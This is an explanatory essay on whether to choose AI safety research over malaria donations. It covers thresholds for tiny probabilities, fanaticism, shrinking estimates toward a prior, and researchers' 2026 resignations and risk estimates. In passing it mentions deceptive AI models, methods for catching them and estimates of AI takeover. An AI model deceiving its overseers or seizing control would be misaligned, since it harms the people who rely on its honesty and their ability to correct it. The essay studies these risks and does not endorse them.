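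Rethink Priorities defends rounding down on the different grounds that our evidence is often too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes any definite probability, and that we may then have good reason to treat their probability as zero. This argument works well against the mugger, since no observation could distinguish a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he has magic powers from a chance a thousand times smaller.

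This argument works less well against the researcher. Nobody observed her 14 in a million directly either, but it comes from dividing a larger estimate, one percentage point, among the roughly 1,000 people who would have to join. If that estimate is reasonable, it is unreasonable to round each person's share down to zero, because the shares would then add up to zero rather than one percentage point. A sceptic would do better to dispute the larger estimate.

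### A day, a career or a whole field

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on what counts as one choice. Buffon's 56-year-old ignores a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying today. If he does this every day for a year, he has ignored a 3.6% chance of dying and may have decided not to buy life insurance. Smith and Monton therefore say a person should consider similar choices together and stop ignoring the risk once their combined risk passes the threshold.

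Research can be divided up in the same way. A forty-year career has about 10,000 working days, each with a chance of about 1.4 in a billion of preventing a catastrophe. The career's chance is 14 in a million, and a thousand such careers would together lower the risk by one percentage point. By Borel's human threshold, one day's chance is negligible but one career's is not. By Buffon's threshold, one career's chance is also negligible, and only the combined chance of the thousand careers is large enough to count.

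Kosonen argues that if each member of a group ignores small chances, the result can be disastrous for the group. Suppose an asteroid is about to hit Earth and a million crews could each fire at it. Each crew has an independent one-in-200,000 chance of deflecting it, and firing takes a little effort. If they all fire, the chance of success is above 99%. But if they all use Condorcet's threshold, each crew ignores its own chance, so no one fires and the asteroid kills everyone.

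To avoid this, they would have to consider whether the group's chance is large enough, a rule that Kosonen calls Collective Difference-Making. This rule helps distinguish research from the mugging. Even if many people paid the mugger, the chance that any of them would get the reward would still be tiny, because every reward depends on whether he has magic powers. Researchers are more like the crews, since they try different methods and one may succeed where others fail. But they also share assumptions, and if no research of this kind can make a superintelligence safe, they will all fail.

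Even the group's chance may fall below some thresholds for ignoring small chances. On the cautious figures, $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. Kosonen considers this large enough to count, and Monton and Borel would agree, but Buffon would ignore it.

The rule also has the odd consequence that whether you should fire at your asteroid depends on how many other people have asteroids to fire at, perhaps on planets you will never hear from. Kosonen doesn't need to settle whether the rule is right. If it is, people who ignore small chances should still take existential risk seriously, because they and others together have a fair chance of reducing it. If it isn't, ignoring small chances leads groups to disaster, which is a good reason not to ignore them.

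The grouping problem also affects outcomes. The probability of human extinction this century may be large, but the probability of extinction between one and two o'clock on 4 January 2055 is very small, so anyone who ignores small probabilities could ignore every outcome by dividing the future finely enough. One solution, Tail Discounting, ranks everything that might happen from worst to best and ignores only the two extreme ends. Kosonen thinks extinction would fall in the middle, because both better and worse futures are fairly likely. Someone who uses Tail Discounting would therefore count even a very small reduction in the probability of extinction.

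Another version fits the critic's complaint better. It sorts the possibilities into those where the catastrophe happens whatever you do, those where it doesn't happen whatever you do, and those where your choice decides it, and it ignores the last group if its probability is too small. Kosonen shows that this can lead people in circles. Take a chance of catastrophe of 5% and an unrealistically high threshold of 2%:

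| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Lives saved for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 5% | 2 |
| Pure AI safety | 3% | 0 |
| Mixed AI safety | 4% | 1 |

Whichever of the three options you choose, you would prefer another. Pure AI safety beats the malaria charity because a two-point difference in the chance of catastrophe is just large enough to count. The malaria charity beats mixed AI safety because a one-point difference doesn't count and the charity saves two lives instead of one. But mixed AI safety beats pure AI safety, because the difference is again only one point and the mixed option saves one life instead of none.

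### A thousand small trades

*Fanaticism* is the view that a chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than any sure good if the outcome is good enough. Hayden Wilkinson defends it in a 2022 paper. One argument for it starts from choices that hardly anyone finds fanatical. In an example from *Expected Value Fanaticism*, one charity saves a life for certain and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. The second saves ten people in expectation, and many people would be willing to choose it.

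Suppose you can save one life for certain, and somebody offers you a series of trades. Each makes success 1% less likely than before but multiplies by ten the number of lives you would save if you succeed. Refusing any one of them seems timid.

| Trades accepted | Chance of success | Lives saved if you succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 10 billion |
| 69 | 50% | $10^{69}$ |
| 1,112 | 14 in a million | $10^{1{,}112}$ |
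| 2,750 | 1 in a trillion | $10^{2{,}750}$ |

Every trade looked like an improvement, yet you began with a certain rescue and will now almost certainly save nobody. Beckstead and Thomas (2021), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must go wrong in one of three ways in a series like this. You can accept the final gamble, which they call *reckless*. You can refuse one of the trades, which they call *timid* because you give up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or you can say that each gamble is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first, which means that "better than" is not *transitive*, as in the circle of charities above.

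Wilkinson chooses recklessness, partly because rejecting it has strange results. One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on how much value there can be, so that each extra life matters less as the total approaches the ceiling. Your decision about a gamble on Earth may then depend on how many happy beings live in a distant galaxy, even though you can't affect them. Kosonen adds that a theory with a ceiling implies that it is better to save some very large number of people for certain than to have an almost certain chance of saving a larger number, however large.

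Fanatics can't keep all their principles either. Jeffrey Russell has shown that, on a fairly mild assumption, complete indifference to what happens in distant galaxies conflicts with another rule that seems hard to give up. Under that rule, we should prefer one gamble to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Kosonen concludes that we will have to abandon some principle that looks compelling, whichever view we take.

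Choosing between careers doesn't require deciding among these views. By the tenth trade in the table, the prize exceeds the number of people alive, and the chance of success is still 90%. The later rows need numbers of lives that may be physically impossible. A more realistic series runs between the two careers, from donating, which saves 1,000 people for certain, to research, which has a 14-in-a-million chance of saving 8.3 billion. If each step again makes success 1% less likely, the series takes about 1,112 steps, and each step raises the number of lives by only 1.4%. Someone who refuses to make success 1% less likely for 1.4% more lives is somewhat cautious, but far less timid than someone who refuses to do so for ten times as many lives.

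So ordinary risk aversion could justify choosing the donations, without any threshold. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that this caution is a mistake because each decision belongs to a longer series. Luck evens out over a long series, so all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to have chosen the option with the highest expected moral value.

The argument depends on how many bets are in the series. If 69,000 people each took an independent one-in-69,000 chance of preventing a different disaster, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be about 63%. Someone who thinks of their career as one of those bets can be more comfortable accepting a small chance of success. But one person has only one or two careers, and humanity can't average its results over many extinctions. The mugger's offers are even worse, because nobody could accept enough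 of them to expect even one to succeed.

### Shrinking the estimate

Everyone in the debate so far has taken the 14 in a million as given. Holden Karnofsky would doubt the number and combine it with a prior expectation, as in the earlier estimate of microdooms. If your prior is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and the calculation gives $X$ with a typical error of $\sigma_X$, the combined estimate is

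$$\frac{\mu/\sigma_0^2 + X/\sigma_X^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\sigma_X^2}.$$

Each number counts in proportion to its precision, so a vague calculation barely moves a firm prior. Suppose you expect a very good career to save 1,000 lives, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and that every calculation has a typical error as large as its own result:

| Lives saved, by calculation | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
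| 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 1,089 |
| 120,000 | 1,008 |
| 1 million | 1,001 |

Beyond a certain point, a larger claim gives you less reason to act than a smaller one. This turns Pascal's sensible doubt about the 20,000 livres into a formula. It also stops the mugger, because promising more now weakens his case. Unlike a threshold, the formula doesn't require anyone to treat a small probability as zero.

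It also reduces the estimate for the safety researcher from 120,000 lives saved to 1,008, almost the same as for the donations. But nearly all of that reduction comes from the shape of the prior. A bell curve this narrow gives almost no probability to a career that saves 100,000 lives, yet the developers of some vaccines have saved millions. A prior that gives more probability to rare, enormous successes shrinks the estimate much less. The wider prior used earlier reduced it to about 10,000 lives. Such a prior can still justify refusing the mugger, as long as the probability that a promise is true falls faster than the promised benefit grows.

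Shrinking barely changes the estimate for malaria nets, which rests on trials, but it moves the estimate for the researcher a long way towards the prior. Someone who prefers the nets for this reason still wants to do the most good in expectation and isn't averse to risk. They think that a calculation with guessed inputs overstates the expected good.

### Wanting to make a difference

Some people would choose the nets even if they trusted both numbers, because they couldn't bear to spend forty years on something that made no difference. "On the Desire to Make a Difference", by Hilary Greaves and others, argues that this desire can conflict with wanting the world to go well.

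Suppose 21 miners are trapped underground, and a rescue crew has a 50% chance of saving ten of them. You can send either a pump or a drill. The pump would save ten others whether or not the crew succeeds. The drill would save all 21 if the crew fails, but no one else if the crew succeeds.

| | Other crew gets through | Other crew fails | What you add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 20 saved | 10 saved | 10 for certain |
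| Drill | 10 saved | 21 saved | 0 or 21 |

Sending the pump gives an even chance of saving 10 or 20 miners in total, while sending the drill gives an even chance of saving 10 or 21, which is plainly better for the miners. But someone who dislikes the risk of saving no additional miners will send the pump.

Caution gives a person a reason to avoid work on preventing extinction only if they give extra weight to their own worst outcome, a career without effect. A person who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes for humanity has an additional reason to do the work, since extinction is one of those outcomes.

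A group of such people can also do worse than they would all like. If a thousand of them choose donations that each save 1,000 lives, they save a million people. If they all become researchers instead, and this lowers the risk by one percentage point as assumed, they save 83 million in expectation. There is still a 99% chance that the whole thousand make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, so a dislike of making no difference could keep them all out of the field. (As before, the two choices come out about even if doubling the field achieves only a hundredth as much.)

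Perhaps an action can make a difference without being decisive. Julia Nefsky, whose work Kosonen discusses, argues that your vote can help elect a candidate even if the candidate would have won without it, provided that the result was still open and more votes could have been needed. On this view, researchers who together prevent a catastrophe have all helped, including those whose projects turned out to be unnecessary. This may comfort someone in the field, but it is less useful for choosing a career, because it leaves open how much helping in this way is worth compared with saving 1,000 people from malaria.

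On Smith's view, a person may prefer the surer, smaller good, since rationality leaves them free to ignore a chance they find negligible or to act on it. Most people also think morality leaves some room for what we want from our own lives, and wanting to see a result from forty years of work is fairly modest. But that desire doesn't change how much good either career does, so somebody who takes the surer job because of it can't conclude that those who became researchers made a mistake.

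The choice may also be less stark than it looks from the figures, because a safety researcher can do useful work without preventing extinction. A method for catching deceptive models might stop another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and the chance of contributing to something of that size is surely much better than one in 69,000. People who care a great deal about making some difference could look for projects that would be useful even if no catastrophe were coming.

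## What have people done with their careers because of these estimates?

Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career AI safety researchers with mentors, have grown roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Far more people evidently want this career now, but it is much harder to show that estimates of the probability of extinction are the reason.

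A twentyfold rise in three years means applications nearly tripled every year ($20^{1/3} \approx 2.7$). The best-known probabilities hardly moved in that time (ESPAI's published median, for example, stayed at 5% until September 2026), so rising estimates can't explain most of the growth. More people may have heard the same numbers, ChatGPT may have made powerful AI seem closer, or the field may have had more jobs.

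### How recruiters describe the risk

80,000 Hours has concentrated on advanced AI since 2025. In its guide for people considering the work, it bases its case on "a meaningful chance" of an existential risk instead of a percentage. It compares building superhuman AI to creating a cleverer species that we can't control and hoping it treats us well forever. It says most readers should "seriously consider dropping what they're doing" to help advanced AI go well.

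The guide also lists what 80,000 Hours considers the best arguments against the risk, such as that AI systems may turn out to be easy to steer, or that several powerful systems may keep one another in check. It doesn't give a number to show how 80,000 Hours weighs these against the arguments for the risk.

80,000 Hours quotes three people it has advised. Zac Kenton, now at Google DeepMind, says that introductions to experts played a big part in getting him an internship. Ethan Perez of Anthropic found the advice more insightful than what his peers and mentors offered. Rosie Campbell got a job at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI "as a direct result of advising". All three credit practical help, and none mentions a probability. 80,000 Hours chose whom to quote, so these accounts may not be typical.

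Its count of more than 1,000 people helped into the field has a related weakness, since some of them would have entered it anyway. The figure of 80% of early MATS participants going on to work on AI safety has the same problem. People who apply to a safety programme already want to do safety work, and the placement rate doesn't show what they would have done if MATS had rejected them.

Transformer reports that many prominent researchers say Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, including his long fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, helped them decide to join the field. Yudkowsky declines to put a percentage on extinction, so an argument or a way of thinking probably persuaded these readers, and any number came later.

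The field's reputation has changed too. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of it as of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic", so a student today might choose it because it is fashionable.

A recruiter could test how a stated probability of extinction affects career choices by randomly assigning people a message with 1%, 10% or no figure, then recording who applies and who is still in the field two years later. Field's randomised warnings and Soares's talk at Harvard tested only what people believed, and a person can raise their estimate without changing jobs.

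### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months. He worked on *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, as he had at OpenAI. He had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for putting safety first, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

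Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability of his own. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake, and he didn't think private companies should decide by themselves to build such systems.

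Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives more of his thread. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, and that people at Anthropic understood it well but expected nobody else to behave responsibly and concluded that they had to get there first. He asked researchers at the companies whether they would want to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

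In October he told the television host Jon Stewart that the break-in at Hugging Face and internal forecasts for models due early in 2027 had turned his curiosity into alarm, according to RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026). Both concern what AI systems can do and how soon, so they could have changed his plans even if he thought a superintelligence would be just as dangerous as before.

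Jacob Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of a rival, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He resigned because he feared that pressure to move fast would lead teams to skip steps. His decision rested on a prediction, so it is harder for an outsider to judge than if he had exposed a particular failure.

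Quitting probably cost Coxon a lot of money. Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left about two months short of that. The company went public on 19 November and ended the day worth about $1.27 trillion. Most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires, according to AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

He still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked why he hadn't given them up. "I like money, bro," he answered, and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. A few days later he pledged all the proceeds to AI safety organisations, but he has not yet named them.

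Coxon also told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave. He said he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back. Ten days later he told AFP that he would ideally do safety research but that there wasn't enough time. He now saw the problem as political and planned to work for a nonprofit, perhaps on forecasting.

These doubts are about safety work at Anthropic, but he worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so he would have had to change roles. If he is right that very dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027, he would have had little more than a year to learn safety work and produce something useful.

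### The Palisade interviews

Later in September, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. One of them, Neel Nanda, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Another, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss.

Palisade admits that its sample is not representative, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. It found people through its own contacts, those who agreed to take part mostly had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon. It had published 12 of its 22 recorded interviews, and the other ten people could be calmer or more alarmed. The series is good evidence that some well-placed people hold these views, but it can't show how common the views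 are.

Another bias may work in the opposite direction. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi, who shares the interviewees' worry, thinks that former employees dominate such projects because the companies discourage current staff from talking about extinction. He mostly blames cultural pressure and sometimes a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. Jeffrey Ladish, the only person from Anthropic in the published interviews, had already left the company because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

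Zvi adds that companies using extinction as marketing would hardly keep their staff quiet about it. This is a fair point against the cruder versions of the marketing theory, but a company might want its chief executive to raise the subject on its own terms and not want 5,000 employees doing so. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind took the suspicion seriously enough to tell viewers that they should distrust what she said because the lab pays her.

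Some interviewees said that the labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That pressure has little to do with anyone's estimate of the risk. Campbell, whom 80,000 Hours had helped into her first safety job, later worked on policy at OpenAI. She found the company increasingly divided into separate groups and harder to influence, and she left in 2024.

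### Similar estimates, different jobs

Some of the people with the highest estimates still have ties to the AI companies. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast as they can, and he thinks they should probably slow down now. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that governs OpenAI's safety practices, though he speaks for himself and not for the board.

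Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought the company's safety culture was broken, although he is not especially worried about existential risk.

| Person | Estimate | What they did | Their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% for extinction within a decade | Stayed at Anthropic | The company is trying its best but has no plan yet |
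| Neel Nanda | At least 10% for extinction | Stayed at Google DeepMind | His work directly reduces the risk |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% for extinction | Works at Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded | Companies should slow down, and could do so alone |
| Paul Christiano | About 50% for a takeover, if AI is built as fast as possible | Left OpenAI's staff in 2021; now oversees it from the board | People should probably slow down now |
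| Jacob Coxon | No figure of his own | Left Anthropic | Only political action will slow the companies |
| David Robinson | Not very worried about extinction | Left OpenAI | Rules fail without a strong safety culture |

Simple arithmetic shows why the estimates predict these choices so badly. Say the probability of catastrophe is $p$, and that a researcher would remove a share $s_{\text{in}}$ of it by working inside a company and $s_{\text{out}}$ by working elsewhere. Staying does more good if

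$$p \times s_{\text{in}} > p \times s_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}.$$

The probability of extinction, $p$, cancels out when someone compares one safety job with another. If Nanda and Irving swapped estimates, neither would have a reason to change jobs unless the swap also changed what he thought his work could achieve. The size of $p$ does matter when someone compares safety work with something whose value doesn't depend on $p$, such as a salary or a career in malaria research.

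Some people use "AI safety" to mean technical research to make models controllable, and others use it to mean political pressure to slow the companies down, as Punto Informatico points out. Two people who chose to work on AI safety because of the same estimate could therefore spend their careers working against each other.

### Does it help to leave?

Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, and that the companies won't stop building these systems just because he leaves. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate the extent to which the race is a pure coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. Both could be right, because Nanda is talking about one employee leaving and Irving about a whole company stopping.

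Stanciuc calls the companies' position a trap, since whoever stops hands the lead to the developer who worries least. Irving objects that a company can still choose to stop doing something very dangerous. He dismissed the companies' September promises to "pace the frontier", or slow down the most advanced AI, as a promise not to "speed up a lot". One company's pause would achieve more if its rivals were far behind or would pause too, but a company that profits from continuing has a motive to be pessimistic about both.

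The effect of an employee's resignation depends largely on the job. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. If his replacement does the job 95% as well, his departure removes only 5% of his contribution to the speed-up. If Nanda left and his replacement were also 95% as good, the world would lose 5% of his contribution to safety. By this reckoning, a quiet resignation has little effect in either case, but O'Callahan's helps slightly, while Nanda's would do slight harm.

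A public resignation can do more. Coxon accepted that his departure would not slow the race by itself, but he hoped to add an insider's voice to the warnings. After more than 115 million views, he had clearly done so. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Wiblin argues that staff who object loudly, and sometimes quit in public, have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He says that many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and that managers fear good researchers will refuse to work there.

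Some of those who spoke up after Coxon's post had already left their labs. Alex Turner, who quit Google DeepMind in June, wrote that stopping AI from killing everyone had been "literally my day job", according to Common Dreams. Coxon's post cannot have caused him to leave, but it may well have made it easier for him to talk about leaving. Jonathan Richard Schwarz had left DeepMind after seven years because of the concentration of power in the labs. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying" but said that no single company or country could solve the problem.

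The tactic is limited because Wiblin's mechanism depends on the companies employing worried people whom managers are afraid to lose. If all of them left at once, the shock might be enormous, but afterwards the remaining staff would have less reason to object and managers would have less reason to listen.

### Does safety work lend cover to a race?

Critics of working at these companies worry that safety teams make a dangerous business look responsible. For example, Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it hire Coxon, who then worked on making its models more capable.

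Anthropic's founding is another example. According to the Los Angeles Times, a group of people left OpenAI to start the company partly because of disagreement about the dangers of AI. Acting on their fears, they created a second company at the frontier, which Coxon now accuses of racing the first. Whether this made the world safer depends on what OpenAI would have done without that rival, which nobody can observe.

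A good reputation can also influence laws. Wiblin was disappointed to learn that Anthropic had quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would make it very hard to halt a dangerous training run. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary would have to convince a court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work, and any order would expire after 45 days.

Wiblin finds it unclear whether the bill's phrase "present or impending" would cover even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the next year. Hubinger's 10% is spread over ten years, or about 1% a year at a constant rate, so it would presumably be even less likely to qualify. If legislators trust Anthropic because it employs people like Hubinger, his candour about the risk could help to pass a law that doesn't cover it.

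People who stay can reply that the company would probably train its models without them, and that their work would then go to people who worry less. Zvi sees some benefit of this kind at Anthropic. He thinks its technical staff understand the dangers much better than people at other labs do, but still considers their grasp of the difficulty woefully insufficient.

Robinson's old job shows how the same work can have both effects. As the lead writer of the safety report for GPT-6 Astra, he helped tell the public about the problems with OpenAI's flagship model, but the report also accompanied a product launch. Zvi reads it as a clear warning that things are horribly wrong, while a customer might be reassured simply because somebody had written a report.

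Christiano found a role somewhat apart from building models. While at OpenAI, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made ChatGPT possible. He later spent two years as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, and now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case present methods fail. On OpenAI's board, he may be able to restrain the company without speeding it up. But he is also one of the most respected people in the field, and his membership lends the company credibility, so the objection applies to him too.

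### Urgency and its costs

Someone who expects extinction within ten years may feel there isn't time to finish a degree or stay in a steady job. 80,000 Hours adds to the pressure by telling readers that an "intelligence explosion" could bring superhuman AI with only a few months' warning.

Its practical advice is more cautious. It suggests spending 20 to 200 hours learning about AI, talking to people in the field and perhaps doing short projects before applying for jobs. At ten hours a week, this takes two to twenty weeks, so most people could do it without giving up much.

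Applying before quitting a job or degree matters because most applicants are rejected. If a fellowship accepts 3% of applicants, someone with average chances who applies to ten such programmes has a $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%, chance of at least one offer. This estimate is optimistic, because the same weakness may lead all ten to reject an application. Someone who applies first still has their job or university place if they are turned down, while someone who quits first might have neither.

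Those who do get in can't easily find out whether the sacrifice was worthwhile. Nanda would leave if he stopped believing that his work reduces the risk, but if it helps avert a catastrophe, he won't be able to see that it did. Coxon has the same difficulty in judging his decision to resign. Two months later, after his warning had been heard around the world, he still didn't know whether he had made a mistake.

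### The harms already here

Researchers who devote their careers to extinction risk aren't working on the damage AI does now. 80,000 Hours accepts that some of this damage is serious. It cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres could use 3% of the world's electricity by 2030. But it argues that companies already measure and report their energy use and that there are known ways to reduce it, while far fewer people work on the risk of losing control of AI.

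That reply depends on the field staying small. MATS applications have risen twentyfold, so a student who wants to work where few others do would need to check whether that still describes the particular job they have in mind. Even a famous problem can have hardly anyone working on its dull but useful parts.

The two kinds of work overlap in places. Robinson left OpenAI over its handling of more ordinary dangers, and the culture he wants would make both its present products and any superintelligence it might build safer. Schwarz's worry about concentrated power concerns companies that exist today. But a better method for catching deceptive models won't cut a data centre's electricity bill or help someone rejected by a biased hiring program, so people who care most about those problems have good reason to work on them directly.
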